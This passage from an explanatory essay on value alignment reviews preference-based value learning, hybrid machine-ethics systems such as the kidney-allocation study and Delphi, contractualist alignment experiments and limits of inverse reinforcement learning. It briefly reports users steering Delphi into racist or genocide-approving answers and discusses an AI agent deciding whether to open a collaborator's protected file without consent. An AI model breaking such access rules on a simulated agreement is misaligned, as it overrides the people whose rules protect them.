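*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to one-off choices by real people. The data came from a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train journeys that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The method sorted the passengers into groups and gave each group its own weights for time, cost and comfort.

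One set of weights for everybody matched 80.7% of the choices on average, and three sets matched 84.5%. About 262 people fell into a group that cared mainly about comfort, 88 into one that put time first and 38 into one that put cost first. The software had no information about why people were travelling, yet 23% of the group that put time first were on business trips, compared with 9% of all passengers. This suggests that the groups reflect real differences between passengers.

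These weights may not reflect values, however. All nine choices concerned the same kind of trip, so we cannot tell whether the business travellers value time in general or just didn't want to be late for a meeting. In *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025) propose letting each person's weights vary with the context, such as business or leisure. They would limit the number of contexts so that the weights could not change arbitrarily from one minute to the next. They have not yet tested this.

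The label "comfort" can also mislead. The researchers defined a journey as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and less time between trains. In the 28% of cases where this definition didn't settle which journey was more comfortable, they let the model decide. When they fitted one set of weights for everybody, comfort received 99% of the weight. They suspect this happened because the model could settle the unclear cases in whatever way best explained people's choices. A value's name is less informative when its definition is this loose, and a passenger who saw the result might wrongly conclude that price hardly mattered to anyone.

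### Who decides what a value means?

In all these studies, the researchers chose the values before any learning began. They can reply that identifying values is a separate step, for which methods such as Axies already exist. In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza propose that a system's owners, builders and users agree on the labels together and then translate them into measurable goals. For a city's traffic system, "safety" might become the number and severity of accidents. This gives people something definite to argue about, but it risks the mistake Chang warns of, replacing a value with a measurable stand-in. Accidents could fall, for example, because parents no longer let their children walk to school.

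People may also disagree about what a value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness can mean a balance of give and take or an equal share of the work. They think a shared meaning is realistic in some fields, such as medicine, but not in every multicultural society. Where meanings differ, a single grounding would misrepresent the disagreement. Two flatmates who both give fairness a weight of 0.8 would seem to agree, even if one wanted to split the housework equally and the other thought whoever paid more rent should do less.

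### Values that people refuse to trade

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one value can make up for a loss in any other. Some people reject such trades. A firefighter might believe that nobody should ever leave a trapped person behind, even if doing so would greatly improve professionalism. Giving rescue a very high weight could reproduce this rule for a fixed set of options, but professionalism would then barely affect ordinary decisions, and a new option with a large enough advantage in professionalism could still override the rule. Gabriel sees the same difficulty in fitting rights into reward maximisation.

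A weighted sum also cannot represent some people who want a balance between values. Suppose three plans are scored on two values. The first scores 10 and 0, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. Someone who insists on a reasonable amount of both values would choose the third plan, but no choice of weights would rank it first. If the weights add up to 1, the third plan always totals 4, while the better of the other two totals at least 5.

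Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that weighted sums are limited and suggest that a neural network could learn more complicated ways of combining values. But people could then no longer read someone's priorities from a few weights, which was the main reason for naming the values. Other researchers put values in a strict order or treat some of them as constraints that rule options out. These models stay readable and can represent a refusal to trade one value for another. They are harder to learn from behaviour, because a firefighter who has never left anyone behind may be following an absolute rule or may never have had a strong enough reason to leave someone.

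## Combining principles, participation and learning

Watching a firefighter may never reveal whether she has an absolute rule against leaving people behind, but a colleague could ask her. Deciding whether a rescue robot ought to follow the same rule would still take a moral argument. Even then, the robot would need a way to apply the rule in a building unlike any that people had discussed, which it might learn from thousands of examples.

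Many researchers conclude that alignment needs a sequence of steps from different fields. Philosophers would work out which considerations may count and why. Designers would ask the people affected how much each one should count. Engineers would train a system to extend the answers to new cases, and the people affected would check what it did and ask for changes. On this view, more work on one step cannot make up for leaving out another. A better moral theory, for example, would not reveal what kidney patients think. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems, adds that when the two fields work separately, philosophers can produce theories too abstract to build and computer scientists may build a faulty version of a theory.

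### What researchers mean by "hybrid"

The usual meaning of "hybrid" comes from Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach. In 2005 they divided attempts to build ethical machines into *top-down* approaches, which start from a moral theory; *bottom-up* approaches, which learn from experience; and hybrids of the two.

People can read explicit rules, and engineers can sometimes prove that a system will stay within them. But rules can conflict. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) gives the example of a drone that can stop only one of two missiles, one heading for a hospital and the other for the country's defences. A rule to protect lives and a rule to protect the defences would require it to stop different missiles. Fixed rules also cannot adapt when social norms change. A system that learns from examples can adapt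 only if someone keeps the examples up to date, and it is harder to inspect. A hybrid system learns, but stated principles limit what it may do.

Kim and colleagues object that this kind of hybrid teaches a machine but does not justify what the machine learns. Allen, Smit and Wallach suggest, for example, that a machine might acquire ethics through simulated evolution, but a norm's survival does not make it right. A few fixed limits do not solve the problem, because whatever the machine learns within them still needs justification.

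Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid approach that derives principles from reasoning and uses data to determine whether an action satisfies them. Suppose a woman steps into the road to catch a bus and you pull her back by force. Under the autonomy principle, you may not interfere with her ethical plans. You observe that a car is coming and that she hasn't noticed it. She planned to cross only if the road was clear, so pulling her back does not interfere with her plan.

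Liscio and colleagues want software to estimate participants' values and participants like Amber to correct the estimates. The table applies all three ideas to the question of age in kidney allocation.

| Proposal | What it combines | How it would handle age |
|---|---|---|
| Allen, Smit and Wallach | Stated principles and learned judgements | Programmers set limits, such as ignoring race, and the system learns from examples how much age matters |
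| Kim and colleagues | Principles from reasoning and facts from data | A principle specifies what must be true for an age rule to be ethical, and researchers find out whether it is true |
| Liscio and colleagues | Software's estimates and people's corrections | Software estimates why each participant cares about age, and participants correct it |

These claims are about different things: how to build a system, how to justify its principles, and who should work out the values. A system could combine fixed principles with learned judgements even if nobody had defended the principles or consulted the people affected. Kim and colleagues' method could reject a rule that everyone in a consultation supported, whereas the process Liscio and colleagues describe has no separate standard for overruling the participants.

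### The decisions inside the kidney study

Freedman and colleagues built a hybrid of the kind that Allen, Smit and Wallach had in mind. They thought general moral theories were too vague to program and could lead to disaster, since a machine told to minimise harm might kill everyone. A system that learned only from examples, on the other hand, might pick up superficial patterns and be unable to explain its decisions. They therefore asked the public which features of a patient may count, and used the resulting list as a very small moral theory. The algorithm then learned from comparisons that involved only those features.

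At every step, the researchers also had to make moral decisions of their own.

| Step | What participants or data supplied | What the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choose features | Lists from 100 people of what ought and ought not to count | To keep the three most popular features and drop the rest, including dependents |
| Describe patients | Nothing | Which ages, drinking habits and illnesses to compare |
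| Compare patients | Choices by 289 people between all 28 pairs of eight patients | Whom to ask, and to require a choice every time |
| Calculate scores | 8,092 recorded choices | To produce one set of scores for everybody |
| Match patients with donors | A simulated pool based on American data | Never to give up a transplant for the sake of a favoured patient |
| Judge the result | Nothing | To take no position |

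Freedman and colleagues left dependents out of their algorithm, so having three small children makes no difference to a patient's priority. Yet 18 participants had listed dependents among the features that ought to count, and only five among those that ought not. The researchers left the feature out because so few people had mentioned it compared with general health, which 44 had listed in favour. But each person could name only four features on each side, so the survey measured what came to mind first. The researchers acknowledge this problem with criminal records, which nine people thought ought to count, noting that 30 might have agreed if asked directly.

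The people who compared patients took seven minutes on average, including the instructions, so they spent at most about 15 seconds on each pair. Having skin cancer in remission lowered the favourite patient's success rate from 94.0% to 76.8%. To see what mattered most, the researchers also fitted a simpler model in which each drawback multiplies a patient's Bradley–Terry strength by a fixed number. The multipliers are about 0.29 for cancer, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.09 for being 70, so age counted most. (The published table appears to print these scores beside the wrong patients, but only this reading fits both the arithmetic and the survey answers.)

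With Q as the largest possible number of transplants, the algorithm's tie-breaking step is to

maximise the sum of the matched patients' scores, subject to at least Q transplants

Suppose a donor could start either of two exchanges, both of which would save the same first patient. The smaller would also save a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks, while the larger would instead save two 70-year-old heavy drinkers with cancer in remission. The algorithm must choose the larger exchange because it produces three transplants instead of two.

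This rule also helps to explain why the order of the patients mattered more than their exact scores. Without it, the fitted scores would favour saving the 30-year-old over the two older patients by 1 to 0.006, while the evenly spaced scores that the researchers tried as an alternative would favour saving the two older patients by 1.986 to 1. Who was saved would then depend on the exact scores. They hardly matter in the study because the researchers had already ruled out saving one patient instead of two.

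The scores mainly affected hard-to-match patients with blood type O or a donor with type AB. Freedman and colleagues do not say whether this uneven effect counts for or against using the scores. The participants could not judge this either, because nobody told them that a patient's age and drinking would matter mainly if the patient was already hard to match. Participants in WeBuildAI at least saw the models built from their answers.

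Kim and colleagues would also question the list of features. They discuss the Moral Machine, a website that has collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. They argue that if its designers leave out race, the results no longer describe a culture accurately, yet nobody has examined whether the remaining preferences are ethically justified. Freedman and colleagues can reply that their participants, not the designers, proposed which features should and should not count. This makes the list less arbitrary, but its popularity with participants does not justify it ethically.

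### Delphi and the attempt to add principles

The kidney algorithm makes one kind of decision about eight kinds of patient. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, tried to predict moral judgements about almost any everyday situation. They trained a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgements from online workers, most of them educated white Americans. Delphi classifies "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong.

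The idea came partly from Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could look for patterns in many people's judgements about particular cases. Jiang and colleagues also preferred examples to rules because examples left less room for their own moral views.

On examples left out of its training, Delphi matched the workers' judgements 92.8% of the time. GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when its prompt included examples, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. Jiang and colleagues took the gap as evidence that developers need to teach models morality explicitly. More recent work makes this less convincing, because language models had apparently already picked up much of this common opinion. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had four models label 2,024 examples from the same collection without any human answers. Their method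 searches for a set of labels that are consistent and help to predict one another. All four models scored at least 81%, and training them further on their own labels worked about as well as training them on human ones.

The 92.8% figure measures Delphi's agreement with the workers, who could be wrong. To test Delphi for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to form statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi denied the right in 1.3% of these statements, and in 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. It also considered eating with the left hand normal in India, where this can cause offence.

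The public found more failures in the online version, which received more than four million queries, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021). The Carnegie Council, a non-profit that works on ethics, reports that Delphi answered that it was okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors also got it to produce answers that were racist or approved of genocide, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

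Jiang and colleagues then tried two ways of correcting Delphi. For Delphi+, they collected new judgements on questions that the public version had got wrong, many of them about social justice. This reduced the failures on the human rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%. Their other system, DelphiHYBRID, adds ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert's theory of common morality, such as a rule against killing. It works in four steps:

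1. Software rephrases the situation and breaks it into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child" becomes "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi judges the whole and the parts, and the ten principles supply further judgements.
3. The software links the judgements and marks which ones contradict each other.
4. A solver looks for the set of judgements that leaves as few contradictions as possible, and this determines the final answer.

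Suppose Delphi labeled genocide acceptable "if it creates jobs" but wrong on its own, and the rule against killing prohibited both. The solver could remove the conflict by rejecting the approval. A person could also inspect the links to find out why.

Jiang and colleagues see this as a step towards *reflective equilibrium*, Rawls's later method, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements until the two fit together. DelphiHYBRID only partly does this, because it can overrule a principle-based judgement in a particular case but never changes the principles themselves.

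Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, reject the whole project of predicting moral judgements. They note that averaging many guesses of an ox's weight can work well because the ox has a weight that someone can check. Averaging moral opinions, they argue, treats the prevailing view as correct, and in parts of Europe the prevailing view is hostile to Roma people. Delphi's training, however, is closer to a majority vote than to an average. If 60% of workers would call an act wrong, the most accurate single answer is "wrong", and the other 40% have no effect on it.

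Talat and colleagues also argue that Delphi does more than describe opinion, because telling someone that an act is wrong is telling them not to do it. They believe that moral progress depends on debate, and that users cannot debate with a model or hold it responsible.

Adding principles addresses some of this criticism, because a principle of impartiality could override a prejudice that most workers share. But it does not restore debate. The researchers chose the principles from one philosopher's theory, and the people who use the system or appear in its examples had no part in choosing them.

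### Simulated agreements in language models

A more recent proposal would make agreement between people the standard for AI alignment. *Contractualism* is the view that conflicts should be settled in the way the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, including Gabriel, 2025) argues that AI systems should aim for such agreements but approximate them when negotiation would take too long. The most thorough method is to have real people negotiate, as in a citizens' assembly. A less demanding method is for the AI system to simulate the negotiation, and the least demanding is to follow a rule that an earlier negotiation might have produced.

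To choose between these methods, Levine and colleagues suggest picking the one with the highest expected value of

(Δu₁ × Δu₂ × …) − C

Here Δu₁ is the first person's gain compared with having no agreement, and so on for everyone affected, while C is the time, computing or effort the method requires. Multiplying the gains protects individuals, because an agreement that gives one person 10 and another nothing scores 0, whereas gains of 3 and 2 score 6.

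One of their examples is a town that bans noise after 10 pm. On New Year's Eve, someone invites all the neighbours to a party and they agree to the noise. Suppose there are two people, and each option's score is the product of their gains minus the effort required. Enforcing the ban takes no effort and gives each person a gain of 1, so it scores 1. Simulating a negotiation takes 2 units of effort but finds an agreement with gains of 3 and 2, so it scores 3 × 2 − 2 = 4 and is worth the effort. If the gains were only 2.5 and 1, it would score 2.5 × 1 − 2 = 0.5, and the system should apply the ban.

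The last result depends on the units, however. If we measured one person's gains in units half as large, the ban would score 2 and the negotiation 5 − 2 = 3, so the system should negotiate. The change doubles the score of every agreement, which doesn't affect how agreements rank against each other, but it leaves the amount subtracted for computing time the same. Someone therefore has to decide how much computing time a person's gain is worth. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one option among several, and their experiment does not use it.

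Researchers gave four language models different instructions for 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In the easy half, breaking a rule would benefit only the rule-breaker. In the hard half, it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In one case, an agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it cannot contact.

When told to apply rules, the models wrote short answers that were nearly always right in easy cases but often wrong in hard ones. When they simulated a negotiation, their answers were nearly perfect in both, but longest. When told to choose between the two methods first, they mostly used rules for easy cases and negotiation more often for hard ones, and both accuracy and length were between those of the two methods. The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from these instructions.

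But Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and decided the right answers themselves, based on what a simulated negotiation would conclude. Models told to simulate one were therefore almost bound to do well. The experiment is good evidence that language models can reason in this way and adjust their effort, but it does not test whether real people would accept the results.

This matters most in the hard cases, where a mistake means breaking a rule that protects somebody. The collaborator may have locked the file for a reason the agent cannot guess, and an agreement that a model simulates is not the collaborator's consent. Levine and colleagues regard deciding when to bring in real people as a central problem. One of their suggestions is to have AI debaters negotiate an agreement on behalf of the parties and let a human committee accept or reject it. Developers could then train models on the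 accepted agreements. Someone would still have to decide who sits on the committee and how much each member's vote counts, as the participants in Pittsburgh did for food donations.

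## Can behaviour show what people value?

Many hybrid methods use software to infer what people value, often from what they do. To do this, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs a model of choice, which is an assumption about how people turn values into actions. Critics accept that behaviour contains information about values, but they object that observation alone cannot supply the model of choice, and that the same actions can be evidence for different or even opposite values under a different model.

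Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. Her rewards are opposite under the two explanations, but both fit what she did.

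We could probably tell which is true by watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but they think this would work only because we already assume a great deal about how people pursue what they want.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

There are several reasons why more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour, and more data helps with only some of these reasons. The table uses the walker who usually takes a quiet street to work as an example.

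| Source of the ambiguity | Example | Does more observation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the reward | Doubling the reward for both streets, or adding 5 to each, leaves her choice the same | No, but her ranking of the streets is the same either way |
| Too few environments | She may care a lot about quiet, or care little about the extra minutes | Yes, if the routes change, for instance because of roadworks |
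| Unknown rationality | She may like the quiet street, or take it out of habit although she would enjoy the busy one more | Not without an assumption about how she chooses |

Rawat and Rust give an extreme case of a reward that fits one environment perfectly. The reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If the walker takes the quiet street 80% of the time, its reward is ln 0.8 = −0.22 and the busy street's is ln 0.2 = −1.61. The gap is 1.39, exactly what the standard formula requires. But these rewards are only her past behaviour in another form, so they would still predict 80% if roadworks made the quiet route twice as long. Watching her during the roadworks could expose the mistake.

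Changing the environment does not remove the ambiguity about rationality. To show this, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, including any created by changing the environment. This covers all the behaviour a real data set could contain.

### Why any reward fits any behaviour

Their argument uses the idea of a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. It contains everything about how a person gets from wanting to acting, including biases, habits and errors. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, an explanation fits when p(R) = π. The proof that behaviour rules out no reward function is short:

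1. Take any policy π, such as always walking down the quiet street.
2. Take any reward function R, such as +1 for the busy street and −1 for the quiet one.
3. Define a planner p that produces π whatever the reward function is. Someone with this planner walks down the quiet street no matter what she wants.
4. Then p(R) = π, so the explanation fits everything she does. Since R could have been any reward function, her behaviour excludes none of them.

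Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial. The planner in step 3 is absurd as a description of a person. To reject absurd planners, we need a standard other than her behaviour, because her behaviour does not show which planners are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann consider three explanations that look just as wrong.

| Explanation | Reward for quiet street | Reward for busy street | Planner |
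|---|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Always takes the quiet street |
| She wants exactly what she did | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| She does the opposite of what she wants | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest immediate reward |

All three explanations predict the same walk, but a machine designed to help her would act differently under each. If she wants nothing, the machine has no reason to act. If she wants exactly what she does, she never makes a mistake and the machine cannot improve on her choices. If she does the opposite of what she wants, the machine should send her down the busy street.

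### Why simplicity does not rule them out

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If an explanation fits, running its planner on its reward function produces the person's whole policy, so the explanation cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Each of the three bad explanations consists of the policy and a few extra instructions, so they are among the simplest explanations possible.

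A realistic explanation is probably longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and product, along with hundreds of other biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but do not prove it.

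Even a short realistic explanation would have an alternative that is almost as short. Suppose the walker likes quiet and plans sensibly. She would behave the same way if she hated quiet and planned as badly as possible, and describing this takes only an extra instruction to reverse the reward and the planner. We therefore cannot use simplicity to decide which explanation is right. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know that explanation first.

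The theorem also limits what a machine can guarantee. *Regret* is the difference between the reward someone gets and the most they could have got. Suppose a machine must choose a street for the walker, knowing only that the reward for each lies between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2. If she loves one street and hates the other, tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1. If the machine favours one street, she may hate that one and love the other, which makes the average regret higher. So the machine cannot guarantee an average regret below 1, which is half the largest possible. Everitt and colleagues proved that this limit holds generally for a machine that does not know the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to IRL because, without assumptions about the planner, even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour does not reveal the reward.

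A real system can do far better than this if it is built on the assumption that people mostly avoid what they hate. People make such assumptions all the time, and they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation or from a preference for simpler explanations. They call these *normative assumptions* and compare the problem to the gap between "is" and "ought" in ethics. The comparison is inexact, because asking what Alice wants from the poker game is different from asking what she ought to want.

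### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

Working inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) systems usually assume either that people choose the best option or that they choose better options more often, according to an exponential formula. The second assumption is called *Boltzmann rationality*. Real people systematically depart from both.

Suppose someone sets an alarm every evening to go for a run, and turns it off every morning. Psychologists often find that people discount the future *hyperbolically*, which means that a reward's appeal rises steeply as it gets very close. Let a reward of size A that is D days away feel as if it were worth A/(1 + D). A lie-in is worth 6, and a run is worth 10 but its benefit comes a day later.

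| When she decides | Lie-in | Run | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day before | 6/2 = 3 | 10/3 = 3.3 | Sets the alarm |
| In the morning | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 | Turns it off |

Most IRL methods assume that each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, in which case her preference would never switch. Software that used this assumption would infer that she values the run more if it were given only her evening choices, and the lie-in more if it were given only her morning choices. Given both, it would have to treat one set of choices as noise.

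*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines mathematically how much it matters if software has the wrong model of how a person turns rewards into behaviour. Let g be the way the person really does this and f the software's model. A person with reward R\* behaves as g(R\*), and the software looks for a reward R that gives f(R) = g(R\*). The model is robust to the error if R is always close to R\*.

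Their measure of closeness runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Subtracting one reward function from the other would not capture this, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes a large numerical difference without changing the ranking. Two sets of tiny rewards can also be numerically close and yet rank all policies in opposite orders. An earlier analysis, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), could classify an inferred reward only as equivalent to the true one or not. With the newer measure, they find that a very mild error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

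A large distance between the inferred and true rewards is serious only if something important depends on the choice. Suppose a walker slightly prefers the busy street, and would take the quiet one 49% of the time if the Boltzmann model were exactly right. A small quirk that the model omits raises this to 51%, so the software infers that she slightly prefers the quiet street. The two rewards rank the streets in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. But she hardly cares which street she takes, so acting on the mistake would do her little harm.

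*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that no realistic model of human choice will be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. This gives defenders of IRL some hope, because psychologists can improve the models even if they never perfect them. Software might also learn the planner from data, though Shah and colleagues found serious practical difficulties when they tried this.

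### People who are still learning

IRL usually assumes that people already know what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a film viewer who is still finding out. They model her as a *no-regret learner*, whose average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can predict her best option by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than her own.

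A person's choices may never show how much she values the options she doesn't choose. Suppose she can choose from four kinds of film and picks a thriller every evening. She might value all four equally, at 0.25 each, or she might value thrillers at 1 and the others at 0. Always choosing a thriller is optimal in both cases, so any estimate of her rewards must be wrong in at least one of them, however many evenings are observed.

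This does not matter if the system only has to suggest tonight's film. But suppose thrillers start to cost extra, and she would give up 0.3 of reward to avoid the charge. She should pay if she likes only thrillers, but watch something else if she likes all films equally. The same problem arises with trade-offs between values. Someone who has always chosen the safer of two cars has shown us which one she prefers, but not how much money or comfort she would give up for a little more safety. The weights in a value system are meant to represent how much she would give up, and we cannot work them out from her best choices alone.

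Observers can learn more from a person who sometimes picks inferior options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner who becomes Boltzmann-rational over time, choosing slightly worse options fairly often and much worse ones rarely. They prove that an observer who just counts these choices can estimate the learner's whole reward function, up to a constant, with an average error that shrinks over time.

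However, the observer must also know the formula's parameter β, which is higher for people who pick the better option more reliably. If a viewer chooses thrillers 80% of the time and comedies 20%, the difference in reward is 1.39/β. With β = 1 the difference is 1.39, and she should accept an extra charge for a thriller that lowers her reward by 1. With β = 2 it is 0.69, and she should refuse. Her choices between the two kinds of film fit both values of β equally well, so the ambiguity about her rationality remains as uncertainty about β.

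### The econometricians' reply

Economists have known for decades that behaviour alone does not determine a reward function. They still estimate reward functions, but they state their assumptions and check whether the resulting model predicts behaviour they did not use to build it. Rawat and Rust cite a field experiment analysed by Todd and Wolpin, who fitted a model to the control group only and used it to predict accurately how the treatment group would change its behaviour. Imitating the control group could not have predicted this change, because nobody in that group had received the treatment.

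The setting can also suggest a reasonable assumption. Lee, Sudhir and Wang studied people who read stories in instalments. They assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets zero reward from it afterwards, which fixes the scale for the other rewards. Their model, too, predicted the results of a field experiment. Researchers do not always have to choose between reward functions, because some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

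Predictive success is weaker evidence when the new situations resemble the old ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual assumption that people plan indefinitely far ahead with a model in which they plan a limited number of steps ahead, and the number depends on the situation. The researchers tested the model on 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. The table shows how often people took the action that each method rated most likely, in episodes not used for training.

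| | Standard IRL | IRL with limited foresight | Imitation without any reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | 54.9% | 64.7% | 68.9% |
| Overtaking | 62.9% | 71.8% | 79.4% |

The more realistic planner clearly helped. But the most accurate method did not model what the participants wanted, so accuracy in a familiar task cannot show that an inferred reward is right. The two IRL methods learned similar rewards, with correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86 in the two tasks. This suggests that the inferred reward did not depend entirely on the assumption about foresight, but both methods could share some other mistake.

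Another approach is to keep every plausible reward function instead of choosing one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use the behaviour of several imperfect people and set a limit in advance on how far each person may fall short of the best possible result. They then discard any reward function under which someone would exceed their limit. Adding people can shrink the remaining set but never enlarge it. If behaviour varies enough, the set can come close to the right one even if nobody performs nearly optimally.

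The declared limits are assumptions too. Suppose a walker chooses the quiet street 90% of the time, and we declare that her mistakes reduce her reward by at most 0.09 per trip on average. If the quiet street is better, she errs 10% of the time, so it can be better by at most 0.9. If the busy street is better, she errs 90% of the time, so it can be better by at most 0.1. Doubling the limit doubles both figures, and a limit that is too strict could rule out her actual preferences. No limit rules out a reward function that makes both streets equally good, since neither choice would then be a mistake. This is again the case of the person who wants nothing, and the researchers need extra assumptions to exclude it.

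How much of this matters depends on the task. Google Maps can suggest good routes even if its designers don't know why drivers like them. Similarly, Skalse and Abate argue that a reward used to help a machine imitate someone does not have to match the person's real aims, but one meant to describe their preferences does. Rawat and Rust warn that if designers confuse what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, a self-driving car could perform well in the city where it learned its rewards and fail in the countryside. The reply from econometrics is convincing where designers can test a system in conditions like those it will meet. It is much less convincing for a system that will have to make unfamiliar trade-offs, because designers may discover a mistake only after it has done harm.

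### Which assumptions are moral?

Many assumptions about a planner are factual. Researchers can test how far ahead someone looks, or whether the walker knows that the quiet street is longer. When the reward is obvious, they can study the planner almost on its own. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. According to the study, the players served less well than they could have because they had distorted beliefs about which serves would succeed.

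Other assumptions concern what counts as a mistake. A system that treats the runner's morning choice as the mistake might make her alarm harder to turn off, while one that treats her evening choice as the mistake might cancel it. Measuring exactly how she discounts the future would explain why she changes her mind, but it would not show which choice deserves support. People also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants gave different answers about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

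These judgements affect how much power a machine has over people. A machine that assumes people always have good reasons will leave the runner alone even when she wants help, while one that assumes they often err has a reason to overrule them, as in the off-switch game. Armstrong and Mindermann point out another danger of assuming good reasons. A company might show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the product and conclude that they really like it.

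Looking inside the person might settle some cases. Armstrong and Mindermann give two possible programs for Alice, one that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and one that estimates it from Bob's behaviour. Anyone who could read the program would know whether she wanted money or Bob. But the reader would have to trust that a variable named "chance of winning" represents that, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

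A useful experiment would study the planner and the reward separately in the same people. Participants could first play games for cash, so the researchers would know the reward and could measure each person's typical mistakes. Some rounds would be under time pressure, which Kim, Jeong and colleagues suggest as a test of their measure of foresight. The researchers would then use each person's planner to infer what that person values in real choices, such as how to travel to work. Finally, they would change the fares or journey times and compare the model's predictions with those of rival planners and of plain imitation. If one planner implied the same trade-offs whether or not people were hurried, and also predicted how they responded to the changes, that would be good evidence for that planner.

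This would still depend on people making similar mistakes in games and on the way to work, which is plausible but would need its own test. It also would not settle whether a system should act on what the runner wants in the evening or what she wants in the morning. The researchers could ask her, but her answer would be more behaviour to interpret and might depend on the time of day they asked.

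## Do people hold values stable enough to record?

If a runner gives one answer in the evening and another in the morning, it is hard to record what she values. Most learning methods assume that she has a settled ranking of the options and that each answer reflects it, perhaps with some random error. If so, asking her more often makes the estimate more accurate. Many psychologists think that people often have no settled ranking and instead form an answer when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind, so a different wording or a different day can produce a different answer.

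*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence for the second view. In a classic experiment, people judged a medical treatment more favourably when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although the figures were equivalent. Participatory designers have come to a similar view through their projects. *The value of values* (Halloran, Hornecker and colleagues) describes users whose values changed during design in response to ideas and prototypes. *Rekindling values in participatory design* (Iversen, Halskov and Leong, 2010) treats helping values to emerge and develop as part of a designer's work.

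The two sides disagree less about values in the strict sense. Kanwal and Tran divide what people want into layers, from momentary urges to abstract values such as security, which they describe as relatively persistent. Someone can care about children and about obeying the law all her life and still waver when a case sets one against the other. But a machine that decides such cases needs a weight for each value, and people may work out those weights only when asked.

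### Asking about the same patients again

Asking people the same question more than once is one way to test whether their rankings are settled. For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues recruited 1,410 people to compare fictional kidney patients in up to five online sessions, about two days apart. Of these, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons between two patients described by eight features, such as dependent children, past violent crimes and years of life to be gained. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that participants would not recognise them.

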